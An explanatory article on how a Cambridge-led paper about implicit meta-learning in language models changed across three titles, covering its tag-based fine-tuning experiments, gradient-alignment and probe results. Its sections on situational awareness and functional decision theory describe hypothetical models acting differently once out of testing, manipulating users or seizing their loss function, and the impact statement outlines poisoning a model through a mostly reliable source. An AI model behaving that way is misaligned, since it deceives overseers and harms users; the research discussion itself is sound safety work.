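# The revisions of Egor Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper on out-of-context and implicit meta-learning, 2023–2024

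## The experiment and the paper's three titles

In 2023 and 2024, a small group of researchers, most at the University of Cambridge, published experiments on how language models learn from statements in their training data. They trained a model on text in which true statements began with one meaningless string of letters and false statements began with another. When they then trained it on new statements, the model relied more on those that began with the first string, although nothing in the new data favored them.

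The paper appeared under three titles. *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023), the first version, appeared at a workshop. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint, followed in October. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the final version, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024).

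| Date | Title | Venue | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Out-of-context meta-learning in large language models* | ICLR 2023, ME-FoMo workshop | D. Krasheninnikov, E. Krasheninnikov, Krueger |
| 23 and 24 October 2023 | *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* | arXiv, versions 1 and 2 | Mlodozeniec added |
| 2023 | *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* | NeurIPS 2023, R0-FoMo workshop | unchanged |
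| 15 May 2024 | *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* | arXiv, version 3 | Maharaj added |
| 12 July 2024 (arXiv); 21–27 July 2024 (conference) | *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* | arXiv, version 4; ICML 2024 proceedings | unchanged |

Version 1 of the paper on arXiv, the preprint server, had the "Meta- (out-of-context)" title, although many people believe the workshop title came first there.

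Dmitrii Krasheninnikov led the project, ran most of the language-model experiments and wrote most of the text. Egor Krasheninnikov, listed in the paper as an equal contributor, built most of the software for training and evaluating the models, and helped with the data, the experiments and the writing. David Krueger advised the project. Egor Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that Krueger began with "a vague notion", which he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov developed into an experimental protocol. Bruno Mlodozeniec contributed an image-recognition version of the experiment, and Tegan Maharaj, of the University of Toronto, helped rewrite the paper in 2024.

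### Fine-tuning, in-context learning and meta-learning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its parameters store what it has learned, and the main model in these experiments has 2.8 billion of them. In each training step, the model receives some text, a formula computes the loss (a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to what actually came next), and an optimizer shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer gets that direction from the gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each parameter. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller dataset assembled for a particular purpose.

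In-context learning, which Brown and colleagues made famous in 2020, involves no such steps. A user writes in the prompt that xyz is Cleopatra and asks what xyz did, and the model uses that statement to answer. The model's parameters don't change, so the information is not carried over to a new prompt.

Meta-learning means learning to learn: a first round of training changes how well, or in what way, the model learns from later data. The standard example is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters θ that minimize

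Σᵢ Lᵢ,test( θ − η∇Lᵢ,train(θ) )

where i runs over a collection of tasks and η is the size of a training step. The expression in the brackets is the model after one ordinary step on a task's training examples. The loss outside them measures how that updated model does on other examples of the same task. So MAML does not ask for parameters that are good at the tasks already. It asks for parameters from which a step of training carries far, and to find them it has to compute gradients through the training step itself, so-called meta-gradients. The Cambridge experiments contain no machinery of this kind. They use plain next-word training throughout, and the question is whether something like meta-learning turns up anyway.

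### How the two stages work

The raw material is a public database of about 2.23 million notable people. From it the researchers took the 4,000 with the most Wikipedia readers, half of them men and half women, and wrote six questions about each: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They blurred the dates on purpose, to the century before 1900 and to the decade for most of the twentieth century. An exact date can give a person away. Somebody born on 20 July 356 BC can only be Alexander the Great, and a model that sees the date has no further need to be told who the person is. (They add that they would not be surprised if the precaution turned out to be unnecessary.)

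Then they replaced each person's name in the questions with an alias, a random string of five characters. A separate training example, called a definition, links the alias to the name. It consists of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The word "define" could have served as the tag, but the researchers used a random string because the model had already learned how definitions work in pretraining, and they wanted any difference between tags to come from their own data.

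For example, xyz stands for Cleopatra in a definition with the reliable tag. Separate examples in the data pair questions about xyz with answers that fit Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen, was born in the 1st century BC and lived in Egypt. In a definition with the unreliable tag, abc stands for Socrates, but the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the United Kingdom, died in the 19th century and worked as a king. Those answers all fit another real person in the dataset. Because an alias means nothing outside the experiment, a definition counts as true if it agrees with the answers given for the same alias, and false if it doesn't.

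Stage 1 is fine-tuning on this mixture. In the ICML version of the paper, it covers 2,800 of the 4,000 people, or 70%. Of these, 1,000 have definitions with the reliable tag and 1,000 have definitions with the unreliable tag. For comparison, another 400 appear under aliases without definitions, and 400 appear under their own names. The researchers train the model on five of the six questions about each person and keep the sixth as a test. The training set therefore contains 2,000 definitions and 14,000 questions, and the model goes through these 16,000 short examples twenty times.

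No training example contains both a definition and a question, so when the model is given a question about xyz, the definition is not in its context. The definition can help only if an earlier update stored it in the parameters in a usable form.

Stage 2 continues training the model from Stage 1, using only definitions of people and aliases that have not appeared before. For example, one definition with the reliable tag identifies bgn as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag identifies qwe as Curie. There are 320 definitions with each tag (400 in the 2023 preprint), and the ICML version adds 320 with a new tag as a baseline. Because there is so little text, ten passes in batches of 256 produce only about forty parameter updates. The model is then tested on all six questions about each person. For both tags, an answer is scored as correct if it is true of the person named in the definition.

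The researchers used Pythia-2.8B, from a family of openly available models common in this kind of research. They measured exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer was identical to an accepted answer. They ran this two-stage experiment with twenty random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups, so the outcome could not depend on how the model happened to process one particular string.

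### What the model did with the definitions

After Stage 1, the model did best on held-out questions about aliases with true definitions, less well on those about aliases with no definition, and slightly worse still on those about aliases with false definitions. True definitions helped because five answers only narrow down who xyz might be, while the definition "Cleopatra" identifies xyz. A model that connects the definition to the questions predicts its training questions better, so training reinforces that connection.

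The small harm from false definitions is stranger. Using them can only hurt the model's answers to training questions about the same alias, yet the model absorbed them to some degree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a model has internalized a statement when it treats the content as true in answering related questions. In the preprint, they concluded that usefulness for predicting other data cannot be the only reason this happens. It probably also matters that the alias and the name appear close together.

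The comparison groups show that, without definitions, the model did not do much worse on aliased people than on people under their own names, so using aliases did not by itself lower the scores much. The model also scored well above zero on aliases it had never seen, because some questions are close to multiple choice. The dataset includes many royals, for example, so "king" is fairly often the right answer even without any information about qwe.

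The main result came after Stage 2, when the model scored higher on questions about new aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. Asked what bgn did, it would tend to answer that bgn was a scientist, whereas for qwe it would tend to guess. The ICML paper describes "small but significant differences". That cautious wording is appropriate because the gap is between two averages, and the model did not accept every definition of one kind and reject every definition of the other.

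A more direct test used the question "What is the name of xyz?", a type that does not occur in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy was lower than on the ordinary questions, but the gap between the tags in Stage 2 was wider. Definitions under the new tag did even better on this test. In Stage 1, two answers are conceivable for abc: Socrates, whom the definition names, and the 19th-century king whom the training answers describe. For aliases like abc, the model gave the name in the definition less often than it did for aliases with true definitions, and it never gave the name of the person the answers described. Five correct facts about a person were apparently not enough for the model to produce the name, but a single line that put alias and name side by side sometimes was, even when everything else in the data contradicted it.

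### Why the second stage is the surprising one

The Stage 1 data themselves explain the difference between the tags. Only the reliable definitions help predict the answers, so the model lowers its loss by relying on them. The preprint called the Stage 1 effect out-of-context learning and the Stage 2 effect meta-out-of-context learning.

Stage 2 offers no such incentive. It has no questions about bgn or qwe, and its loss measures only how well the model predicts the definitions as character strings, which are equally easy to learn under either tag. The training losses on the two kinds of definition were practically the same, so the model had learned both sets of strings about equally well. Yet it answered questions as if it had taken in more of one set than of the other. Since the tags are arbitrary and the people new, only Stage 1 can have caused the difference.

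This is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the outcome to MAML. Stage 1 leaves the parameters at a point from which further ordinary updates generalize helpfully, because favoring the reliable tag would be the right policy if someone added questions about bgn and qwe, distributed as in Stage 1. Ordinary training reached this point without the explicit search that MAML uses, so the effect was later named implicit meta-learning.

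The result would be less surprising if the model had simply learned in Stage 1 that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't". It would then read the Stage 2 text as stating that bgn is Darwin and that qwe isn't Curie, and answer accordingly. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov responds to this explanation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a post of 17 July 2024 that shares the paper's title. He argues that it doesn't explain why the model would change how it updates on new text, as opposed to using the tags' meanings when the tags are in the prompt. The preprint had similarly argued that the loss rewards the model only for giving high probability to the string about qwe, and that this explanation would not have let anyone predict the result in advance.

 

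The reply's reasoning is a little too broad, since it would apply to nearly all learning from text. Models routinely answer questions using statements in their training data, though the loss measures only next-word prediction. The difference between the tags still needs an explanation, and the point about updates holds for that difference.

In a side experiment in the ICML version, the researchers put each definition directly before the questions about its alias. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, and it did the same for aliases it had not seen before. This is in-context learning, and it is unsurprising. In the main experiment, by contrast, the tag is absent when the model is asked the question, so it can only have had its effect earlier, through the way training on the definition changed the model's parameters.

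### When the tag is only mostly right

In the main experiment, each tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was true or false, but no real source is that consistent. The researchers therefore weakened the correlation. They defined α as the share of people under the reliable tag whose definitions are true, and set the share of false definitions under the unreliable tag to the same value. The main experiment corresponds to α = 1. At α = 0.5, each tag appears equally often with true and false definitions, so it cannot be used to predict whether a definition is true.

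At α = 0.5, the difference between the tags disappeared, and how much the model internalized Stage 1 definitions depended only on whether they agreed with the answers. This control rules out the possibility that the procedure produces a difference between any two random strings. As α rose above 0.5, the difference appeared and grew.

The most striking result is at α = 0.95, where 95% of people under the reliable tag have true definitions and 5% have false ones, with the proportions reversed under the unreliable tag. The training answers support the true definitions and contradict the false ones. Yet on the question "Who is xyz?" the model internalized the false definitions under the reliable tag more than the true definitions under the unreliable one. The tag outweighed the direct evidence about the individual alias, so the model learned a mostly accurate source's false definitions along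 with its true ones.

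## The 2023 versions and the term out-of-context learning

Submissions to the ICLR workshop ME-FoMo in early 2023 could have four pages of content, or five in the final copy, according to the workshop's *Important Dates and Links*. The October preprint had no such limit. Its abstract follows the workshop abstract closely, often word for word, so the changes are easy to spot.

In the workshop abstract, Krasheninnikov and colleagues credited Brown and colleagues with introducing "in-context meta-learning" and presented their own finding, "out-of-context meta-learning", as its counterpart. They called their finding "an important and surprising capability" of language models. In the October abstract, they credited Brown and colleagues with "in-context learning", dropped "important" and "surprising", and renamed their finding meta-out-of-context learning, or meta-OCL. In the workshop abstract,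 both phenomena are kinds of meta-learning that differ in where the information comes from. In the October abstract, the counterpart of in-context learning is out-of-context learning, and "meta" refers to a further effect on top of it.

Other edits widened the claim. The October abstract adds an image-recognition task, and the title refers to neural networks instead of large language models. In the workshop abstract, the phenomenon "may lead" models to internalize useful-looking text more readily. In the October abstract, this became "our results suggest" that it does. "Appropriate contexts" also became "appropriate circumstances", presumably to keep "context" for its technical meaning. The old term "out-of-context meta learning" remains in the data appendix of one copy of the preprint.

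### Two effects, two terms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the two differences between the tags separate names. They used out-of-context learning (OCL) for the Stage 1 difference, which helps the model predict its training answers, and meta-OCL for the Stage 2 difference, which doesn't help it answer any training question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues said they chose the term "out-of-context" to stress that the definition influences the model's answer despite being absent when the model answers the question, and to avoid confusion with in-context learning.

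The name works badly on that second point. If a user's prompt includes "xyz is Cleopatra" and the model answers that xyz was a queen, that is in-context learning. Suppose instead that the model was trained last week on a line linking xyz to Cleopatra, and the user types only "What did xyz do?" If the model answers "queen", it has used what the preprint called out-of-context learning. This learning took place during training, through ordinary parameter updates, and in that sense language models learn nearly everything they know out of context. A reader who knows the older term "in-context learning" will expect "out-of-context learning" to mean something else that a finished model does with a prompt.

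The preprint also has two definitions of OCL. The introduction defines it as the model relying more on true definitions than on false ones. The caption to the opening diagram defines it as the use of information from the training data when predicting a new example. A model that believed true and false definitions equally would show OCL in the caption's sense but not in the introduction's. The longer term is awkward too, and the punctuation of the title, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning*, seems designed to show that "meta" belongs with "learning". Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) had already borrowed "out-of-context" in September, in *Taken out of context*.

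The October preprint already included the control that put definitions in the prompt. The researchers ran it with a single stage of fine-tuning and used the Stage 2 aliases only for evaluation, since a model can use a definition in its prompt without an update.

### How general the effect is

The effect persisted in language models under several changes to the setup. The researchers found it when they merged the two stages into one, though they considered that test less clean because the two sets of data might interact during training. They also found it with a wordier definition, in which the tag preceded "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra." On a second dataset, about books, films and other creative works, the effect on ordinary questions was smaller. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is unsurprising because the task requires factual knowledge, such as that Socrates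 did not live in the UK. GPT-Neo and Llama 2, two other families of openly available models, gave similar results.

The evidence from T5-3B, a model with separate components for processing input and producing output, is weaker than the main text suggests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report there that single-stage training produced both OCL and meta-OCL on both datasets. In the appendix, they call the OCL effect in the same runs "barely visible" and say of meta-OCL that "it is not clear what is actually going on", because accuracy was falling.

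Two further experiments did not use pretrained language models. In the first, each of 8,000 aliases stood for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias such as xyz and a number such as 42. A question gave the alias and a list of eight numbers, and the model had to answer whether the alias's number was in the list. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on this material, with twelve questions per alias in Stage 1. Both differences between the tags appeared across fifty random seeds, so the effect does not require knowledge of famous people or of English.

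In the number task, the right number can also almost always be worked out without the definition, by comparing the lists. Half of the twelve answers are "yes", and six random lists that all contain the right number will almost never share another one. The small model evidently didn't do this well, so the definitions could still help. When the researchers gave it more questions per alias, it answered held-out questions much better, and the true definitions stopped making a difference.

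The second experiment, by Mlodozeniec, used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A three-by-three grid of digits replaced the alias, and a grid of letters replaced the person. In a definition, the network received a picture of the digits with a row of black and white squares on top as the tag, and had to produce all nine letters. In a question, a border surrounded one digit, and the network had to produce only the letter for that position. The experiment used a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, with 28.6 million parameters. Once the data contained at least 50 pairs of grids, the network did much better on questions about grids it knew only from definitions with the reliable tag than about grids it knew only from definitions with the unreliable tag, and the gap grew with the number of pairs.

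The image task was also meant to test whether repeated data caused the effect. The language models went through their fine-tuning data ten or twenty times, which is not how companies usually pretrain such models. In the image task, the researchers generated new examples at every step, so the network almost certainly never saw the same picture twice. This only partly rules out repetition as the cause, because the network still saw the same pairs of digits and letters many times in different handwriting.

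Krasheninnikov and colleagues concluded that the effect is "quite general" and might be a property of gradient-based learning in general. Two toy tasks are weak evidence for such a broad claim, although they do show that the effect requires neither pretraining nor a transformer.

The researchers tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. On questions about which name an alias stood for, both differences between the tags disappeared whenever the name came before the alias. This fits the "reversal curse", which two other groups described at about the same time: a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model trained on "Cleopatra xyz" learns to predict xyz from Cleopatra, but the questions require it to predict Cleopatra from xyz.

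With the order alias, name, tag, the Stage 2 difference disappeared on the naming questions and weakened on the ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that the model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag at the end cannot affect its prediction of the name. With the order name, alias, tag, results on the ordinary questions fit neither pattern. They showed no significant Stage 1 difference but an apparent Stage 2 difference, because accuracy fell for the unreliable tag. The researchers wrote that they did not know why and suspected a different mechanism.

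### Three explanations

Both 2023 abstracts mention two possible explanations, and the October preprint discusses a third.

The gradient alignment hypothesis concerns the training process itself. Suppose the optimizer takes one step of size η on a definition d. To a first approximation, the loss on a related question q becomes

L_q(θ − η∇L_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η ∇L_q · ∇L_d

The last term multiplies the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero, and training on the definition does not improve the answer.

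Optimizers usually compute each update from a small random batch of examples. Smith and colleagues showed in 2021 that this favors parameters at which the gradients of different batches are similar, and more strongly so when the batches are smaller. The hypothesis is that Stage 1 therefore moves the model to a region where the gradients of reliable-tag definitions align with those of the matching questions. In Stage 2, an update on "bgn is Darwin" with the reliable tag would then also shift the answers about bgn toward Darwin, even though the data contains no such question. Nichol and colleagues had argued in 2018 that gradient alignment is the key ingredient of MAML, and that several ordinary training steps in a row already produce some of it.

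The 2023 preprint's only test of the mechanism was whether larger batches weaken the effect, as the hypothesis implies they should. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of the main model, in a single stage until convergence, with a range of batch sizes and five random seeds. Meta-OCL shrank as the batches grew, and it practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset. According to the appendix, the trend might be reversing at a batch size of 32. The result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the researchers did not measure the gradients and batch size also affects other things, such as how noisy the updates are. They measured alignment directly for the 2024 version.

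The selective retrieval hypothesis assumes that a model stores facts in its parameters and retrieves them when needed. In Stage 1, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, learns that the reliable ones help it answer questions, and comes to use those more. In Stage 2, it stores new definitions close to the old ones with the same tag, so it also favors the new ones with the reliable tag. The model may therefore store both kinds of new definition equally well and favor one only when answering, which would fit the nearly identical training losses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test the hypothesis in 2023, but suggested looking for circuits in the network that suppress definitions with the unreliable tag. They also considered it compatible with gradient alignment, which would explain why training produces the effect, while selective retrieval would explain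 how the parameters implement it.

In the third explanation, already discussed, the tags come to mean "is" and "isn't". The researchers called this an interpretation instead of a principled explanation, but found it interesting because it bears on whether language models learn the meaning of their training text or only which words tend to occur together. The number-list experiment limits the version in which the model attaches a tag to a concept of "isn't" that it already has. A model trained from scratch on aliases and numbers has no such concept, so it would have to build the distinction from the Stage 1 data alone.

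### Situational awareness and functional decision theory

The preprint's safety argument starts from the Stage 2 result. If a model absorbs information because that information looks useful, even when this doesn't lower its training loss, it may acquire knowledge or habits that its developers did not expect.

One example is situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows it is a model and can recognize whether it is being tested or deployed. Such a model could behave well in safety tests and differently afterwards. The relevant facts appear in research papers and other reliable-looking text, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues thought a model could plausibly come to believe them through OCL or meta-OCL.

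Their other example concerns principles of reasoning. A language model trains on a short-sighted objective, since the loss for each prediction depends only on the next word. Unlike an agent rewarded for distant outcomes, it has no evident reason to influence the future. Functional decision theory might give it one. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if its choice determined what every copy of its decision procedure does, which can make it rational to cooperate with similar agents. A model that adopted the theory might treat its own later predictions as made by such copies. It could then accept a worse result on the current example to make later examples more predictable. In a system that recommends content, this could mean manipulating users so that their choices become easier to predict. At the extreme, a very capable system might seize control of its own loss function.

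The experiments support only the first step of this argument. They show that a model absorbs statements about who an alias stands for and answers questions as if those statements were true, which falls far short of acting on a theory of rational choice. Training would also discourage the behavior, because sacrificing accuracy on the current example raises the loss that the optimizer is reducing. The researchers called the mechanism hypothetical and wrote that they wanted to understand it to rule out or prevent such scenarios.

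### Reliable sources before the final title

The 2023 versions already contained the idea in the 2024 title. Both abstracts give "text from authoritative sources" as an example of what a model might internalize more readily. The October introduction opens with the point that knowing the content of a Wikipedia article probably helps more, on average, in predicting other text than knowing the content of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then describe their result as a tendency to internalize text that looks as if it comes from a reliable source.

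Both 2023 titles present the paper as being about a kind of meta-learning, and neither mentions sources or reliability. The comparison with Wikipedia was only an illustration, since the data contained random tags and no text from either website. The researchers listed this as a limitation and said an important next step was to test on the kind of data used to train real language models.

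## The 2024 rewrite for ICML

### Why the researchers changed the term

In a July 2024 post, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov writes that many people found the term "out-of-context learning" confusing. As an example, he mentions that NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, rejected the paper although every reviewer had voted to accept it. The researchers then switched to talking only about implicit meta-learning.

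The post doesn't give the date of the rejection or quote the decision, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered. The rejection probably came in 2023, since NeurIPS announces its decisions in September. If so, the researchers didn't drop the term immediately, since it is still in the title of the October preprint.

In the ICML paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they wanted to center the story on implicit meta-learning, a separate reason from readers' confusion. The two reasons are compatible, because the old vocabulary made readers learn a name for the Stage 1 difference before they got to the Stage 2 effect, which was always the surprising one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also say the rewrite with Maharaj aimed to make the paper easier to understand.

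Neither the paper nor the post explains the phrase "trust more reliable sources". It probably came from the comparison between Wikipedia and 4chan in the October introduction, which the rewrite extended to the whole experiment.

### The new vocabulary

| October 2023 preprint | ICML version |
|---|---|
| meta-out-of-context learning (meta-OCL) | implicit meta-learning (IML) |
| out-of-context learning (OCL), for the Stage 1 difference | no separate name; the phrase survives in a few passages |
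| variable | alias, though "variable" remains in many sentences |
| X₁ and X₂ | Stage 1 and Stage 2; X₁ and X₂ remain as names for the two datasets |
| two define tags | two define tags that represent a reliable and an unreliable source |

The new name was also ambiguous. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues had described a kind of implicit meta-learning in which a model learns how to adapt from one step to the next within a single sequence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that their usage instead follows the MAML paper, where the learning takes place across many parameter updates.

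The abstract changed more than the terminology did. The October abstract opened by citing Brown and colleagues and did not mention the tags. The ICML abstract opens with the finding that language models may learn which documents are useful and adjust their updates accordingly, then describes the random strings and the further fine-tuning. It drops the citation of Brown and colleagues and the two hypotheses about the cause, and adds the effects of model size and batch size and a mention of experiments on the model's internal activity.

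The ICML abstract refers throughout to usefulness and does not use the title's words "trust", "reliable" or "sources". The rewrite that put "sources" in the title also removed the example of authoritative sources, which dated from the workshop abstract.

In the experiment, a definition is useful exactly when it is reliable, because it helps the model predict the answers exactly when it agrees with them. Elsewhere, a statement can be reliable but of little use in predicting other text, like an accurate table of tide times, or false but quite useful, like a rumor repeated on thousands of pages. The experiment varies whether a statement helps to predict other training text, so the abstract describes it more exactly than the title does.

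### A tag with no record

The ICML version adds a new tag to Stage 2 as a baseline. Comparing only the reliable and unreliable tags can't show whether Stage 1 makes the model absorb more under the reliable tag or less under the unreliable one, since either would produce a gap.

When asked "What is the name of xyz?", the model was most accurate for aliases defined under the new tag, less accurate for those under the reliable tag and least accurate for those under the unreliable tag. On this test, Stage 1 seems to have made the model learn less from definitions under both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one.

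Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result, which they describe as a limit on how far the effect generalizes to question types missing from the fine-tuning data. When they trained a model on both stages' data at once, it absorbed definitions with the reliable tag better than those with the new one. The order of training therefore probably matters, since only in the two-stage version does the model learn the old tags before it is trained on the new one.

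This result fits poorly with the paper's title. A model should trust a source with a perfect record more than one with no record, but on the most direct test of what the model had learned, it trusted the source with the perfect record less.

### Measuring the gradients

The preprint had proposed gradient alignment as an explanation without measuring any gradients. For the ICML version, the researchers took a model during Stage 1 and looked at the people they had set aside for Stage 2, so the model had trained on none of the definitions or questions involved. They computed the gradient of each definition and the gradient of each question about the same alias, and asked how similar the two were. The score for a group of definitions is

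E[ρ] = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions about each alias and ρ is some measure of similarity. The formula averages over the questions about one alias and then over all the aliases. The main measure is cosine similarity,

ρ(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ means that only direction counts.

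The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. Only Stage 1 can have caused this, so even before Stage 2 begins, training on a new definition would help the model more with the matching questions if the definition carried the reliable tag. This is much better evidence for the hypothesis than the preprint had.

The researchers compared each definition's gradient only with the gradients of questions about the same person, because the models have more than a billion parameters and only a few gradients of that size fit in memory at once. They could not check whether the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag also align better with those of questions about other people. Such alignment would suggest the models were doing something less specific than learning the fact that bgn is Darwin.

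The choice of measure matters too. In an appendix, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also report the squared distance between gradients, and there the difference between the tags is absent or reversed. Squared distance depends on length as well as direction:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b

Two long gradients can therefore be far apart while pointing in almost the same direction, so the result need not contradict the one for cosine similarity. But it weakens the link to the proposed cause, because the bias that Smith and colleagues described favors low variance, and variance is an average of squared distances. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note in the ICML paper that a bias toward low variance favors aligned gradients only if their lengths are fixed.

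In a sense, gradient alignment also comes close to restating the effect, since a small step on a definition improves the answers to the matching questions only if the gradients align. It is harder to explain why Stage 1 aligns them more under one tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that alignment does less harm to the training loss when the definition and answers agree. They conclude that alignment is part of the mechanism, but leave open whether the optimizer's preference for low variance or something else produces it.

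The preprint's test of batch size used Pythia-1B, the smallest model in the family in which the effect was noticeable. The ICML version uses the main model, Pythia-2.8B, again trained in a single stage until convergence. The effect weakened as batch size grew and practically vanished at about 16,000 examples, nearly the whole dataset.

However, as the gap narrowed with larger batches, accuracy also fell for every group of aliases. A model that has learned less overall has less room to show a difference between two parts of its data, so the gap might have narrowed for reasons unrelated to the optimizer's preference. The researchers say this makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion. Their abstract reports only that smaller batches tend to go with a larger effect, which the data support.

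### Searching the model for the tag

The researchers could now test selective retrieval, the other hypothesis from 2023. If the model answers questions without retrieving stored definitions that had the unreliable tag, its internal activity during a question about xyz should depend on which tag introduced xyz.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used linear probes to look for such a difference. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here logistic regression, trained to predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). One probe was trained to predict whether an alias had a definition in the model's training data, and another to predict which tag the definition carried. The researchers ran the probes on models that had completed only Stage 1, using questions of a single type. No alias appeared in both the training and the test set for a probe. Guessing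 would give 50% accuracy.

Both probes failed with the standard order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. The likely reason is the reversal curse. A model trained on definitions that begin with the alias learns to predict the tag from the alias, so a question containing the alias can lead it to recall the tag. When the tag comes first, the model learns only to predict the alias from the tag.

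The effect on learning appears with both orders, so the model does not seem to need a record of the tag when it answers. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one would have been, because a network can hold information in a form that a linear classifier misses, and the paper calls the failure only "some" evidence. The failure still counts against the simplest form of selective retrieval. In his post, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov more bluntly calls the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

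The researchers find a refined version of the hypothesis plausible. In this version, the model may retrieve information only from wherever it stores reliable definitions, and get random noise for any alias that has none there. It would then not need a label for which tag an alias had. But the researchers also see a difficulty, because real information and noise ought to look different inside the network, and the probe could not even detect whether an alias had a definition.

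This also affects how to read "trust" in the title. A person who distrusts a newspaper can usually remember a story, recall where it appeared and discount it. The probes showed no sign that the model does the last two. The reliable tag seems to have its effect mostly while the model trains on the definition, so the paper settles on saying that the model "internalizes" definitions with that tag more.

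### Real words in place of random strings

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report in a short footnote that they tested the third explanation, that the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". They skipped Stage 1 and trained a model only on the new definitions, with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. If the random strings work only by acquiring these meanings, the real words should have much the same effect.

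The model absorbed the "is" definitions better only when the test asked who an alias stood for. It showed no such advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, whereas the random strings had produced a difference on both kinds of question.

The footnote gives no numbers and does not describe the format of the definitions. If the researchers kept the tag first, the model read lines like "is not qwe Curie", which barely reads as a denial in English. The model also had no practice in answering questions about aliases, because that practice comes in Stage 1. The result is a reason to doubt that learned meanings explain everything, but ruling them out would require a better-matched comparison.

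### More cautious in some claims, bolder in others

The 2024 rewrite restored the "may" that the October abstract had dropped. The final title includes "may lead", and in the abstract the researchers say they demonstrate that models "may learn" indicators of usefulness. This wording suits the evidence, because experiments with random strings can show that ordinary training can produce the effect, but not how often it does so on ordinary text.

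Other claims became bolder. In the introduction, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first "unambiguous" empirical demonstration of implicit meta-learning from standard optimization based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of updating a model on small random batches of data. A footnote adds that they mainly used Adafactor, an optimizer more elaborate than plain SGD that rescales the gradient separately for different parameters. The claim still holds, because Adafactor is a normal choice for language models and has no meta-learning component.

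The word "unambiguous" is harder to defend. The behavioral result is clear, but whether it counts as meta-learning depends on where ordinary generalization stops. In his post from the month of the conference, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov lists as an open question whether implicit meta-learning can be defined precisely enough to distinguish it from more "mundane" forms of generalization.

The ICML paper also keeps the claim of generality, saying the evidence points to "a general property of deep networks", and relies on the same two toy tasks as before. It describes the effect in the number task as weak, though statistically very clear.

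The researchers also expect the effects to become more prevalent as models and datasets grow. Their experiments with larger Pythia models suggest this, but do not show how much of the result comes from a stronger tendency to learn from tags and how much from the larger models' better knowledge of the people in the definitions.

### Limitations and the impact statement

In the ICML paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the lack of a conclusive explanation their work's chief limitation. They also acknowledge that they measure internalization in several tasks without defining it formally, and that they used only toy datasets. They omit the preprint's caveat about repeated passes over the data, though it applies as much as it did in 2023 because the language models still trained on the same examples many times.

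In a new impact statement, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that if developers could teach a model which sources to rely on, this could be very useful against misinformation. It might also reduce bias, if someone can produce unbiased data and fine-tune the model on it as a reliable source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the same mechanism could also do harm, which may outweigh the benefits. Conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings are widespread, so statements that support them can look consistent with much of the training data. These statements could poison a model, whether or not anybody intended it. The experiment makes this a reasonable worry, because the model gave more weight to statements with a particular tag only because they matched the answers elsewhere in the data. It would have done the same if those answers had been false.

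An attacker might exploit this by publishing many statements that fit the rest of the data and then adding a few false ones under the same name. The test with tags that were right 95% of the time is a small-scale version of such an attack, and the model absorbed the false definitions under the mostly reliable tag.

On the safety of more advanced systems, the statement keeps the preprint's concern about situational awareness. It concludes that, because models can use their training data in sophisticated ways, there may be reason to remove some kinds of information from it, such as material that would especially help malicious actors and descriptions of how developers evaluate and monitor their models.

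Functional decision theory is now mentioned only briefly in the impact statement, as a particularly concerning principle of reasoning that a model might pick up from text. The longer argument, about a model that makes worse predictions now to make later ones easier, moved to an appendix.

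## The old term and the new claim after publication

Krasheninnikov and colleagues dropped the term "out-of-context learning" in 2024. By then, Berglund and colleagues had already taken "out-of-context" from the workshop paper, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and applied it to reasoning instead of learning.

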